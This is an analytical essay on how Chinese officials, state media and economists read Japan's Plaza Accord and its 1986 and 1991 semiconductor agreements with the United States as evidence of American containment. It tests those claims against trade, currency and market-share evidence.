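# How Chinese commentators read Japan's 1980s chip and Plaza Accord experience as a warning

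## The 1985 currency agreement and the chip agreements of 1986 and 1991

Chinese commentators on the United States treat Japan's experience in the 1980s as a warning. Japan was then America's main economic rival and led the world in memory chips. In September 1985 it joined four Western governments in the Plaza Accord, an agreement to push down the dollar. In 1986 Japan and the United States signed an agreement on chip prices and foreign firms' access to the Japanese chip market, which they renewed in 1991. Japan's share and land prices later collapsed, a long period of weak growth (the "lost decades") followed, and its chip makers lost their lead.

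Many Chinese officials, journalists and economists give these events a single explanation, the containment reading, according to which Washington used the agreements of the 1980s to hold down a rising rival and is now doing the same to China. Their main present-day evidence is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since 2022. Other Chinese economists reject parts of this explanation, and much of the disagreement is about what Japan agreed to.

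### The high dollar and the Plaza Accord

The dollar rose by about a quarter between 1980 and 1984. The Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker had raised interest rates to end double-digit inflation, while the Reagan administration ran large budget deficits. High interest rates attracted foreign investors, who had to buy dollars to buy American bonds, and their demand raised the dollar's price. The Congressional Research Service, in *Exchange Rates*, gives the budget deficit as the main cause, because the government competed with private borrowers for savings. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts more weight on Volcker's interest rate increases. Either way, the main cause was American policy, though low interest rates abroad helped.

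A strong dollar made imports cheap for Americans and American exports expensive abroad. By 1985 the United States had a large trade deficit, and Congress was pressing for protection. On September 22 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In their communiqué (Ministers of Finance and Central Bank Governors, 1985), they declared "some further orderly appreciation of the main non-dollar currencies" desirable and stood ready to cooperate to encourage it, but they published no target exchange rate. The document does not mention chips and consists mostly of promises about domestic policy. The United States promised to reduce its budget deficit and resist protectionism. Japan promised to deregulate, open its financial markets, expand consumer and mortgage lending, and manage monetary policy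 "with due attention to the yen rate."

The Lowy Institute commentary describes Japan as a willing participant, but one that feared harsher trade restrictions if it refused. This account gives some support to both sides of the later argument over whether Japan signed under duress.

A central bank lowers the dollar by selling it. When the Bank of Japan, for instance, sells dollars from its reserves for yen, the supply of dollars and the demand for yen both rise, so each dollar buys fewer yen. Expectations can also lower the dollar considerably before any sale takes place. Cross (1985), in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, the official American account, records that the dollar dropped sharply on the day after the meeting, before any central bank had intervened, because traders concluded that Washington no longer welcomed a strong dollar. When Tokyo reopened after a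 holiday, companies and investors rushed to buy the cheaper dollars, and the Bank of Japan met the demand with massive sales. By the end of October, the United States had sold about $3.2 billion and the other four central banks about $5 billion. The dollar was then about 13 percent lower against the yen than in the week before the meeting.

Some of these figures are evidence against the idea that the operation was aimed at Japan alone. Cross's totals for three successive two-week periods add up to about $1.84 billion of American dollar sales against German marks and $1.36 billion against yen. The dollar had also been falling since February. Frankel (2015), in *The Plaza Accord, 30 Years Later*, treats the accord as shorthand for a change in American policy that began in January 1985, when James Baker became Treasury Secretary.

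The yen kept rising, from about 240 to the dollar before the meeting to about 150 by early 1987. The yen's value in dollars rose 60 percent, from 0.417 to 0.667 cents, while the dollar's value in yen fell 37.5 percent. This often causes confusion, because commentators who cite different percentages may be describing the same change.

The effect on exporters was severe. A Japanese product priced at 24,000 yen cost an American buyer $100 at the old rate and $160 at the new one. If the maker held the price at $100 to keep the customer, it received 15,000 yen instead of 24,000. Japanese importers benefited, because $100 worth of foreign oil now cost them 15,000 yen instead of 24,000.

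### Japan's research project and the American complaint

In 1976, a decade before the first chip agreement, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought rival companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, into a joint research programme to develop methods and equipment for putting far more circuitry on a single chip. The programme, called the Very Large Scale Integration project, lasted until 1979, and the companies ran a shared laboratory in Kanagawa, south of Tokyo. Its results included an advance in electron-beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a fine beam of electrons.

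Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong (2025), in *Chips in Japan*, give the usual estimate of public spending on the project, about $150 million, while *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives $300 million. Sources also disagree about the project's value. Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, credits it with letting Japanese firms introduce a new generation of memory chip six months ahead of the Americans. Negrine and colleagues note that companies did not send their best people to such consortia. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, thinks that people sympathetic to the American chip makers have greatly exaggerated MITI's part, and points instead to firms' close ties to large banks, which let them keep investing through a slump.

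The product in dispute was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working-memory chip in computers. According to Irwin, Japan's share of the DRAM market rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 percent to 20 percent.

In June 1985, during a deep industry slump and three months before the Plaza meeting, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' lobby, filed a complaint under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against foreign trade practices he judges unfair. The association's main grievance was access to Japanese customers. In 1984 American firms had made over 83 percent of chip sales in the United States and 55 percent in Europe, but 11 percent in Japan. Irwin points out that this evidence was circumstantial. Japan had removed most of its formal barriers by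 1975, and its big electronics companies made many of their own chips and bought others from long-standing partners, so it was hard to say which government policy the complaint was about.

The other grievance was dumping, or selling abroad below the cost of production or the price at home. Micron, a small Idaho memory maker, brought one case. Intel and two other firms brought another over EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its contents without power. The Commerce Department then opened a third case itself, an unusual step, against newer DRAMs. These cases would have ended in heavy duties, and Irwin writes that Japan gave way in the negotiations to avoid them. The claim that Japan yielded to American pressure is therefore correct for the chip agreement.

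### What the 1986 texts contained

The two governments reached an agreement on July 31, 1986 and signed it on September 2. The main text, which GATT circulated to its members as *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), was to run for five years. Washington suspended the newer DRAM and EPROM cases. In return, MITI would collect cost and price data from each Japanese exporter and prevent sales to the United States below "company-specific fair value." Japan also agreed, in vaguer terms, to monitor its exports to third countries.

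Bartl explains that the Commerce Department set a separate price floor for each company, equal to its average cost for a product plus 8 percent for profit. A company that made a chip for $2.00 could not sell it in America for less than $2.16, while a more efficient rival that made it for $1.50 could charge as little as $1.62.

A serious objection to this formula is that chip makers' costs fall as they gain production experience. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China*, cites research finding that the cost of a DRAM chip fell by about 20 percent each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. A company that expects this will price early chips below their current cost and recover the money later. According to Bartl, the economist Kenneth Flamm argued that the Commerce Department ignored this effect. Some of what American law treated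 as dumping may have been ordinary pricing for the industry.

On market access, the main text committed Japan to urging its companies to buy foreign chips and to setting up an organization to help foreign firms sell them. The 20 percent figure appeared only in a secret side letter. In the version published in The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), the Japanese government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market within five years. It says this "can be realized" and welcomes the prospect, adding that the outcome depends on competition, sales efforts, Japanese buyers and both governments. American officials treated the letter as a guarantee, while Japanese officials maintained that they had only agreed to support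 a goal. The wording is closer to the Japanese view, though Japan should have expected the United States to measure sales against the figure.

### Tariffs, renewal and expiry

Enforcement went badly. MITI had no legal power to order production cuts, so it pressed companies through official forecasts of supply and demand, and some firms were slow to comply. On April 17, 1987, Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. He cited continued dumping in third countries and poor access to the Japanese market (Reagan Library, 1987). The tariffs covered less than 0.4 percent of American goods imports from Japan by Bown's calculation, but they were a major public rebuke to an ally. Reagan lifted the sanctions on $51 million of goods in June and, in a further statement (Reagan Library, 1987), on another $84 million in November,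 once the dumping had stopped. The sanctions on the remaining $165 million, which concerned market access, stayed until 1991.

The European Community also objected, fearing that Washington and Tokyo had set up a cartel at its expense. In 1988 a trade panel ruled that Japan's control of prices in third countries broke international rules. In the United States, computer makers organized against the price floors because they raised the price of memory.

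The 1991 agreement, which took effect on August 1, dropped the price floors. Japanese firms would keep their cost records and hand them over within fourteen days if a dumping case arose. The 20 percent figure for foreign firms' share of the Japanese market moved into the main text, with a deadline at the end of 1992 and a clause that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor." Japan accepted the published number, and the United States dropped its last tariffs. To general surprise, the foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the final quarter of 1992.

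Sources disagree about the date of the 20 percent target because it was a private expectation in 1986 and a public goal in 1991, and some accounts confuse the two. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, places the "recognizes" wording in 1991 and credits it to Clayton Yeutter on the American side. But Yeutter was the trade representative who signed the 1986 papers, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that his successor, Carla Hills, signed the later agreement. The museum has evidently assigned the 1986 letter to the 1991 agreement.

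By 1996 foreign companies held nearly a third of the Japanese market, and the Japanese government wanted the arrangement to lapse. It expired at the end of July. On August 2 the two sides agreed on a looser three-year successor. The Roanoke Times (1996) reported that under the new agreement, industry associations would gather the statistics and the governments would stop measuring market share.

The Plaza Accord and the semiconductor agreements were separate, though commentators often treat them as a single American demand. Finance ministers and central bankers from five countries negotiated the accord, which dealt with currencies in general and carried no penalties. The semiconductor agreements covered one industry and were negotiated by American and Japanese trade officials, and Washington enforced the 1986 terms with tariffs. The accord also affected chip prices, because a stronger yen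 raised Japanese factories' yen costs in dollar terms. Even so, evidence that the accord did harm is not evidence that the chip agreements did, or the reverse.

### Who speaks for China

The Lowy Institute commentary asserts that China, knowing this history, long ago rejected any repeat of the Plaza Accord. "China" in such sentences can mean a diplomat, a newspaper columnist or a professor, whose statements do not carry the same authority.

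Foreign ministry spokespeople give the government's position at regular press briefings. When one compares American policy today with how the United States treated Japan in the 1980s, the comparison is official, though a short answer to a reporter is rarely a worked-out economic argument. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the leadership's announcements and runs commentaries under its writers' own names, which carry less official weight. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its foreign-affairs commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a pun on "voice of China," are a fairly good guide to the party line.

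Global Times belongs to the People's Daily group but has a more nationalist, combative style. Its editorials are good evidence of what the party is content to see in print, but weaker evidence of what the government plans to do. China Daily is a state-run English-language paper for foreign readers, so its articles may be better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send abroad than of the debate at home. Both papers also publish opinion pieces by outside contributors, whose views readers can easily mistake for the paper's own.

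Most Chinese academics who write on Japan work at state universities or state research institutes, and some advise the government. They still speak for themselves, within limits that censors set, and they disagree publicly about exchange rates and industrial policy. Industry figures know the technology best and have no authority over policy, but they have money at stake. A Chinese maker of chip tools gains customers when Beijing promotes self-reliance, its policy of making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut them off. A phone company that needs the best available chip may see that policy differently, much as American computer makers did when their own government set a minimum price for memory chips.

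## The claim that the Plaza Accord caused Japan's stagnation

In the currency half of the containment reading, Washington forced Japan to accept a stronger yen, which crippled Japanese exports, and the lost decades followed. Chinese commentators conclude from this that China must never let other governments set the value of the yuan. Few of them spell out every step of this argument, and they disagree about how much blame Japan's own government deserves.

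### Who has made the claim

Tasker, in the Financial Times article *China Gets Japan Wrong* (2010), described the claim as a theory from Japan's nationalist fringe that the Chinese authorities had adopted to justify resisting a large rise in the yuan.

Xinhua published a mild version of this claim in August 2018, as Chinese and American officials prepared for their first major trade talks in more than two months. According to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese state media cites Japan's 'lost decade' when warning of risks*, Xinhua blamed both the steep rise of the yen and Japan's "domestic policy mistakes." It added that Japanese companies had moved production abroad, innovated faster and become more competitive, which does not fit well with the idea that Japan's exporters were crippled. A longer copy of the report in AJOT, an American transport journal, includes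 Xinhua's closing advice to learn from the Japanese government's poor handling of events and from the companies' successful adjustment.

Cui Tiankai, then China's ambassador in Washington, said more bluntly that it was an "illusion" that anyone could impose a second Plaza Accord on China, in remarks China Daily published on August 31, 2018. He was saying what China would refuse and did not explain Japan's slump. The quotation was used again in 2026, and some readers may think it is new. Pettis (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Plaza Accord and Its Relevance for China*, dates it to "last month" but links to the 2018 page.

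The claim came back because European politicians had started to complain about the yuan. In June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the currency was as much as 30 percent undervalued and proposed a new Plaza Accord. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited an IMF estimate of 15 to 16 percent but thought times had changed too much for another accord. Then on August 28 Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal proposed a currency agreement that governments would enforce with tariffs.

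Global Times answered Merz on June 22 in an editorial, *The world does not need a new 'Plaza Accord'* (2026). It states as fact that the accord "plunged Japan into its 'lost decades'" and leaves out the Japanese policy mistakes that Xinhua had mentioned. A day later the state-run site China Economic Net ran a cartoon, *A New Plaza Accord?* (2026), with the answer "Not for China" in its title. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), in *美国有人坐不住了* (2026), replied to Ip that most scholars consider the accord the main cause of Japan's long slump, without naming any of them.

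*A new Plaza Accord won't fix global imbalances* (2026), an opinion article by Liang Yan in China Daily, makes a different argument that does not depend on what happened to Japan. Liang denies that the yuan is undervalued. China's current account (the balance of trade plus income from abroad) had a surplus of $735 billion in 2025, but Liang argues that Chinese investors sent much of that money back abroad, so the surplus did not push the yuan up and the central bank had little need to hold it down.

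The most thorough Chinese rejection of the claim is a column in the business newspaper First Financial Daily (第一财经日报, 2018). It appeared in December 2018, four months after the Xinhua article, and is available on the website of Peking University's School of Economics. The columnist acknowledges that most people in China blame the accord for Japan's depression and industrial decline, but argues that this view is wrong. Six years later, the same media group's English service repeated the common view in Yicai's *China, US Aren't Likely to Agree Plaza Accord-Like Deal for Yuan*.

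### Whether Washington forced Japan

The columnist in First Financial Daily writes that the Japanese government favoured the accord because it hoped a smaller American deficit would end complaints about Japanese exports. In *Japan's Past Has Lessons For Beijing* (2010), Pettis, an American who teaches finance at Peking University, wrote that Tokyo let the yen rise "under threat of trade sanctions" and had no choice, since a country with a trade surplus has the most to lose in a trade war. In 2026 he objected to the story that the United States forced the accord on an unwilling Japan. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want a policy and also fear the penalty for refusing it, but the 2010 account gives the Chinese claim much more support.

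The main evidence in Pettis (2026), *The Plaza Accord and Global Imbalances*, is the Maekawa report. Japan's current account surplus had reached 3.6 percent of GDP in 1985, and Prime Minister Nakasone Yasuhiro had set up a commission to decide how Japan should respond to its trade imbalances. In 1986 the commission called for a "historic" move away from dependence on foreign demand. In Pettis's summary, it recommended that Japan import more, improve housing, shorten working hours, raise disposable incomes and give households fewer reasons to save. A stronger yen suited this programme because it made imports cheaper for households. The report shows that influential Japanese wanted the economy to change in the direction the accord pushed it. But it came out after the accord, so it is weaker evidence of why Japan's finance minister agreed to it in September 1985.

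Pettis also argues that Japan had no standing to complain, because its earlier intervention had helped push the dollar up. This argument is less persuasive, because American policy was the main cause of the strong dollar.

How far the yen rose matters as much as whether Japan consented. The published communiqué had no target, but a secret annex did. According to Holland's *As US mulls new Plaza Accord, China should learn from Japan's fate*, in the South China Morning Post, the annex aimed for a 10 to 12 percent fall in the dollar, from 240 yen to about 211 to 216. The dollar was at 200 yen by the end of 1985 and 155 by the following summer. Japan had agreed to a moderate rise, but the yen rose so much that the Japanese government was soon trying to stop it. Corbett and Ito (2010), in VoxEU's *What should the US and China learn from the past US-Japan conflict?*, point out that Washington changed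 its position too. It agreed to stabilize exchange rates in the Louvre Accord of February 1987, and in their view American pressure over the yen essentially ended there, apart from an episode in the mid-1990s.

### What the strong yen did to exports

The yen's rise hurt Japan's economy. Export volumes fell about 6 percent in 1986, according to Pettis, and economic growth dropped from roughly 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The Japanese call this kind of recession *endaka fukyō*, or strong-yen slump. But according to a history of the period by ESRI, the Japanese Cabinet Office's research institute, the slump soon gave way to the longest boom since the late 1960s, driven mainly by domestic business investment.

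In a short International Monetary Fund study, "Did the Plaza Accord Cause Japan's Lost Decades?" (2011), Joshua Felman and Daniel Leigh responded to people who treated Japan as a warning against currency appreciation, citing a 2010 People's Daily article as an example. They found that Japan's real exports kept growing in the five years after the accord, by an average of 2.5 percent a year. That was half the rate of the previous five years, but "crippled" overstates the damage.

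Exporters had some protection from the yen's rise. By the end of 1986, the yen had risen 46 percent against the dollar but only 30 percent in real effective terms, which compare it with the currencies of all Japan's trading partners and adjust for inflation. Holland notes that the price of oil also fell by 70 percent in dollars and 80 percent in yen between November 1985 and July 1986, which greatly reduced costs in a country that imported most of its energy.

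The First Financial Daily columnist also notes that in 1995 Japan had 149 firms in the Fortune Global 500, against 151 American ones, and that the Japanese firms had 37 percent of the group's total revenue, against 29 percent for the American firms. These figures somewhat overstate Japan's position, because Fortune converts revenue into dollars and the yen was then very strong. Even so, so many Japanese companies would probably not have made the list if the accord had ruined them ten years earlier.

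There is also some evidence for the claim. A 2022 opinion column in the South China Morning Post argues that Japanese prices had adjusted to the old exchange rate, so the change was a severe deflationary shock that eliminated manufacturing jobs. The Lowy Institute commentary notes that some export manufacturers went out of business when the dollar fell as low as 81 yen, but that was in 1995, after a separate dispute. Corbett and Ito explain that the yen jumped whenever Japan resisted American demands for numerical import targets, and that the jump soon reversed. This episode is better evidence than the accord that American pressure hurt exporters in the 1990s.

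### How the American deficit both rose and fell

Global Times cites the American goods deficit with Japan, which rose from about $46 billion in 1985 to over $55 billion in both 1986 and 1987, and concludes that the accord did not solve the problem. The First Financial Daily columnist calls the accord a success on this point, because the total American trade deficit had fallen to half its 1985 level by the early 1990s. Both sets of figures can be correct, since the columnist's cover American trade with the whole world over a longer period.

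The time matters because a stronger yen raises the American import bill before it lowers it. In the earlier example, the American price of a Japanese product rose from $100 to $160. If Americans bought 100 of them before the change and buy 80 afterwards, the bill rises from $10,000 to $12,800. It falls below $10,000 only if they buy 62 or fewer, and buyers take a while to find other suppliers. Economists call this pattern the J-curve, after the shape of the trade balance on a graph, which dips before it climbs. Corbett and Ito put the delay at 18 months in Japan's case, which runs to about March 1987. Most of the period in the editorial therefore came before the effect began.

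The change in the American trade deficit also depends on which countries are counted. A cheaper dollar helped American exporters against competitors everywhere, so the total deficit could halve even though the deficit with Japan did not. The columnist agrees with Global Times that the yen's rise did not reduce Japan's surplus with the United States, and finds this astonishing.

The editorial can therefore fairly use these numbers to warn Merz that a currency agreement may do little, at least quickly, about one country's deficit with another. They do not show that the accord failed, since it aimed to lower the dollar against several currencies, or that Japan escaped unharmed. The surplus grew by a fifth in dollars, from $46 billion to $55 billion, but appears to have shrunk by about a quarter in yen, the currency in which Japanese firms paid their workers. It fell from about 11 trillion yen,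 at 240 yen to the dollar, to about 8.3 trillion, at 150. These conversions are rough because the exchange rate moved constantly.

An American recession in 1990 and 1991 also cut imports, so the halving of the total deficit does not prove that the accord worked either.

### From the strong yen to the lost decades

Japan's stagnation is hard to explain as a direct result of weak exports, because the economy grew very fast for several years between the accord and the slump. Share and urban land prices tripled from 1985 to 1989, and share prices started to collapse in January 1990. The IMF study therefore tests a more careful version of the claim, in which the strong yen forced Japan to stimulate its economy, the stimulus produced a bubble, and the bubble's collapse produced the lost decades.

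To stimulate the economy, the Bank of Japan cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to banks, five times between January 1986 and February 1987, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and left it there until May 1989. The government added a large spending package in 1987, though the economy had been recovering since the second half of 1986. The IMF paper cites estimates that interest rates in 1986–88 were up to 4 percentage points too low by a Taylor rule, a formula that derives a suitable interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. It concludes that the stimulus was larger than Japan needed, partly because officials worried too much about the yen.

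Low interest rates do not always cause a bubble, and the IMF study gives two other reasons why Japan had one. Financial deregulation had let large companies raise money directly from investors, so the banks lost their best customers and lent to property developers and home buyers instead. Bank credit to these two groups grew by about 150 percent between 1985 and 1990, compared with 77 percent for private credit as a whole. The second reason is that the government took no regulatory or tax measures against the property boom until 1990.

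Other countries have recovered from a crash much faster than Japan did. Japanese banks had very little capital to absorb losses. A bank whose capital equals 3 percent of its assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 3 percent of their value. The banks also held shares in allied companies and had accepted land as security for loans, so the crash reduced the value of both their investments and their collateral. The authorities then put off making them admit their losses. Banks kept lending to companies that were already insolvent, a practice known as zombie lending, which held back productivity into the early 2000s. Government budget tightening in 1997 and the Asian financial crisis made things worse.

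West Germany also signed the accord, and its currency rose against the dollar by about as much as the yen did. It cut interest rates by less than Japan, and its exports and economy kept growing. This is only one case, but it suggests that an appreciation of that size was not enough to cause decades of stagnation.

The First Financial Daily columnist, much like the IMF, blames interest rates that were too low for too long, the opening of Japan's financial markets in 1984 without proper supervision, and the government's poor handling of the aftermath. The columnist also blames closed markets and fixed ties between companies and their suppliers, which discouraged innovation. American negotiators had demanded changes to some of these arrangements. The columnist suggests that Japan might have escaped the depression earlier if it had given way sooner, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson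 Chinese commentators usually draw.

### Whether the accord was an indirect cause

Defenders of the Chinese claim can reasonably answer that the Bank of Japan cut interest rates because the yen was rising, and that the accord caused at least part of that rise. If the low rates fed the bubble, the accord contributed to it, even though the damage came through the banks rather than exports.

Critics of the claim concede much of this. Corbett and Ito write that Japan held its interest rate at 2.5 percent in the hope of slowing the yen's rise, and Pettis and Holland give the same account. The communiqué also committed Japan to strengthening domestic demand and expanding mortgage lending, so some officials saw a boom in domestic spending as fulfilling that commitment. Some writers outside China share the belief that the accord contributed to Japan's stagnation. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024)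 calls it "a crucial factor", alongside ageing and a technical slowdown. The Brussels think tank ECIPE argues in *Should China Revalue its Currency?* that the yen's rise weighed on the Japanese economy throughout the 1990s.

But the indirect argument has two weaknesses. The dollar was already falling before the Plaza meeting, so the yen would probably have risen anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The accord is responsible only for how much faster and further the yen rose as a result, which nobody can measure with confidence. Also, fear of a strong yen explains the interest rate cuts of 1986 quite well, but it doesn't explain well why the rate was still 2.5 percent in early 1989, when the economy was booming and the yen had passed its peak.

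Pettis argues that the rate cuts undid the benefits a strong yen could have brought. Households buy imports, so a stronger yen raised their real incomes at the expense of exporters. But households were also the main lenders to Japan's banks through their savings, while companies and the government were the main borrowers. Lower interest rates therefore moved income from households back to companies, which invested it in factories and property that could not earn a return. He thinks Japan should have accepted a year or two of slow growth instead. This was harder to recommend in 1986 than it is now, because exporters were in trouble and policymakers had no modern property crash to learn from.

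The economist Ronald McKinnon offered a subtler theory of how the United States harmed Japan in the years after the crash. He argued that because Washington had long resisted a weaker yen, Japanese firms came to expect the currency to rise and held down wages to stay competitive, which led to deflation. He therefore advised China to keep the yuan at its old rate of 8.28 to the dollar. Shi Jianhuai of Peking University disputed this in *"美德"真是"两难的"吗？* (Shi, 2005) ("Is 'virtue' really a dilemma?"). McKinnon's theory assumes that exchange rates have no effect on the current account, which Shi considered unproved. It also assumes a negative risk premium on assets in the home currency, meaning that investors accept a lower return on them than expected exchange rate changes alone would explain. Shi thought that this did not apply to emerging markets such as China. Corbett and Ito object that Japanese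 wages fell because growth was slow, not the other way round.

On this evidence, the accord was one of several causes of Japan's stagnation. Xinhua's 2018 account, which gives two causes, is much closer to the record than the Global Times account of 2026.

### What follows for the yuan

A reader can blame the accord without concluding that China should hold the yuan down. Corbett and Ito conclude instead that a country with a booming economy should let its currency rise and keep interest rates high enough to prevent a bubble. Holland warned that if Chinese officials believe the strong yen itself ruined Japan, they may respond to any rise in the yuan with cheap credit and so repeat Japan's actual mistake.

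According to the 2011 IMF analysis, China was better placed than Japan had been because it had less debt, a managed exchange rate and controls on foreign money coming in. The debt comparison used figures that ended in 2008, before China's own long credit boom, so it is out of date.

Some Chinese economists want a stronger yuan for China's own sake. Xie (2024) compared China's trade surplus of 4.5 percent of GDP in 2023 with Japan's 3.2 percent in 1985 and argued that a stronger yuan would encourage consumption and discourage overcapacity.

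Beijing's refusal to take orders from abroad does not depend on any theory about Japan. Corbett and Ito noted in 2010 that Chinese leaders objected to the pressure itself as much as to its economic effects. Pettis replies that an exchange rate always involves two countries, so neither can treat it as a purely sovereign matter. Yet the 2026 proposals give Beijing some reason for suspicion. The 1985 accord carried no penalties, whereas Ip wants tariffs because China, unlike Japan and West Germany, is not an American ally and does not want to cooperate.

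Yu Yongding, who served on the Chinese central bank's monetary policy committee from 2004 to 2006, rejected both American demands and most of the usual Chinese argument. In *Releasing the Renminbi* (Yu, 2019), he wrote that the yuan had undoubtedly been undervalued for many years. Washington was then asking for a stable yuan because it feared that China would let the currency fall to offset American tariffs. Yu wanted China to refuse so that the market could set the rate. In Caixin's version, *China Shouldn't Give In To U.S. Demand for Stable Exchange Rate* (2019), he also accepted that correcting a misaligned currency often takes international coordination, which was the stated purpose of the Plaza Accord.

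## The claim that American pressure destroyed Japan's chip industry

The view that the United States acted to contain Japan is better supported for chips than for currency, because Japan signed the 1986 agreement to escape American duties. But this does not show that the agreement, or any other American action, ruined Japan's chip makers.

### The Global Times account

Global Times published an unusually full version of the claim in August 2022, the month the United States enacted the CHIPS Act to support its own chip industry. The reporters, Chen Yan and Zhao Juecheng, start in 1982, when the American authorities arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi for trying to steal IBM's technology. They then turn to Toshiba, which had secretly sold machine tools to the Soviet Union. In June 1987, they write, Washington closed Toshiba's American factory and banned all its products for two to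 five years. The 1986 agreement made Japan guarantee foreign firms 20 percent of its market, punitive tariffs followed, and the Japanese industry began to lose its advantage. Its share of the world chip market fell from 50.3 percent in 1988 to 10 percent in 2019.

The part about the agreement contains two mistakes. Japan did not guarantee the 20 percent, and the anti-dumping cases came before the agreement, though the tariffs came after it.

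Hao Min, who studies technology security at the University of International Relations in Beijing, told the reporters that the Semiconductor Industry Association was behind American action against both Japan and China. The association did lobby for action against Japan, and supported the CHIPS Act. But Bown records that the American chip industry opposed both the 2018 tariffs on Chinese chips and the restrictions that began in 2019 on sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

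Chen also offers evidence that complicates his story. He worked for a Japanese company during the dispute, and he recalls that Japanese firms put up with American demands through the 1990s as long as they could still make money in America. A chip industry insider told him this reflected a kind of confidence, since the firms had beaten the Americans once and assumed they could safely make concessions. The recollection is decades old, but it suggests that complacency contributed to the decline.

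### The IBM and Toshiba cases

The IBM case was about mainframe computers, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* described as a tough business in which a short delay could ruin a company. In the autumn of 1981 the FBI set up a fake Silicon Valley consulting firm called Glenmar Associates, and IBM gave it some real confidential documents. By January 1982, according to Time's *Now, from the FBI*, representatives of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric had approached Glenmar for data on IBM's newest computers. In June the FBI charged twelve Hitachi and five Mitsubishi employees.

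Global Times writes that information released later showed the case to be a sting. The American press had already described the sting in detail that same summer, and by August Hitachi's lawyers were alleging entrapment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi charges entrapment*. Hitachi pleaded guilty early the next year. It had paid $622,000 for the documents, according to Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty*, and the court fined it $10,000. Mitsubishi Electric maintained its plea of not guilty. IBM also sued both companies, so the fine was not the whole cost, but it is hard to see how the case could have damaged Japan's memory business.

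The Toshiba case matters more because Global Times describes a punishment that never became law. A subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, had sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines (Global Times reports four), which American officials believed helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted the subsidiary and two of its executives of illegally supplying parts and software for the machines. The time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The offence was under Japanese law and was unrelated to chips.

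At the end of June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar all Toshiba imports for two to five years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Tech Monitor reported estimates that a ban would cost the company $1 billion to $2 billion a year in American sales. Global Times evidently had this vote in mind. But the vote only amended a trade bill, which still needed approval from the House and the president. American companies that bought from Toshiba lobbied hard against the ban, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) reported in October that nobody knew whether it would survive.

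The American sanctions on Toshiba did not close any factories. In 1988 House and Senate negotiators agreed on a compromise milder than the original proposal, and Reagan put it into effect that December through an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Negotiation and Implementation of Trade Agreements*. Toshiba Machine could not sell to the United States for three years. Its parent, Toshiba Corporation, could not sell to the American government for the same period, with some exceptions, but could still sell to everyone else. Congress also stopped the Defense Department from buying Toshiba goods for resale in military stores, except microwave ovens made in America.

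Japan's foreign minister, Uno Sosuke, still objected to the sanctions, which he said his government "cannot overlook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988). The threat of a full ban had also badly frightened Toshiba. Yet the company ranked second in the world in chip sales in both 1990 and 2000, according to Asia Times' early 2023 point-by-point rebuttal of another Global Times article.

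### When Japan lost its share, and to whom

The 50.3 percent figure comes from Japan's economy ministry. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst who has studied the industry since the 1970s, gives a peak of 46 percent, also in 1988, in *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*. The industry veteran Makimoto Tsugio gives 52 percent in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Rise and Fall of Japanese Semiconductors*. The counts probably differ because each analyst includes different companies and products, and the gap makes little difference to the argument.

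The timing of the decline matters more. Japan's share kept rising for at least two years after the 1986 agreement. Hutcheson finds that it slipped slowly at first, fell faster from 1992 and was 10 points below its peak by 1994, or about 36 percent. If the ministry's figure of 10 percent for 2019 is roughly comparable, Japan lost about 26 more points after 1994, although the market-share arrangement with the United States expired in 1996.

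A country's market share can also fall while its sales grow. According to 谷光's *90年代後半の日本半導体産業の特色* ("Features of the Japanese semiconductor industry in the late 1990s"), the world chip market grew from $15 billion in 1982 to more than $80 billion in 1993. Nakaya (2012), in *日本半導体産業の課題* ("Challenges for Japan's semiconductor industry"), calculates that Japanese chip companies grew by about 4 percent a year in the 2000s, roughly half the world rate. At those rates, a country that starts with 30 percent of the market has about 21 percent ten years later, even though its sales have risen by almost half.

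American firms overtook Japanese ones in the overall chip market in 1993, largely through microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. But Korean firms were the winners in DRAM, where South Korea passed Japan in 1998.

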